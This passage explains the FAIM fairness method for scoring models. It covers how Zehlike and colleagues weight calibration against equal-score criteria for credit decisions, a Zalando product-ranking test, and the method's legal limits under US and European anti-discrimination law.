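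For credit, the positive outcome is default. Zehlike and colleagues suggest that small or well-secured loans could have weights of 0.5 for calibration, 0.35 for equal scores among people who would repay and 0.15 for equal scores among those who would default, because wrongly refusing such a loan may do more harm than wrongly granting it. For large loans with little security, equal scores among people who would default should get more weight than equal scores among those who would repay, because default does more damage.

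In a test on product rankings at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, equal weights raised the model's recall for little-seen brands from 1% to 12%, while precision for those brands fell from 75% to 60%.

Explicit weights make a compromise easier for a court or regulator to examine, but they don't show which compromise the court or regulator would accept. FAIM also changes scores differently for each group, so section 106 would rule it out for American employment tests. In Europe, a court might treat the adjustment itself as direct discrimination, which is harder to justify than a neutral practice with unequal effects. Zehlike and colleagues recommend FAIM only where the recorded outcomes are reliable and comparable across groups. For other cases, they prefer methods that aim for demographic parity or otherwise don't depend on those records.
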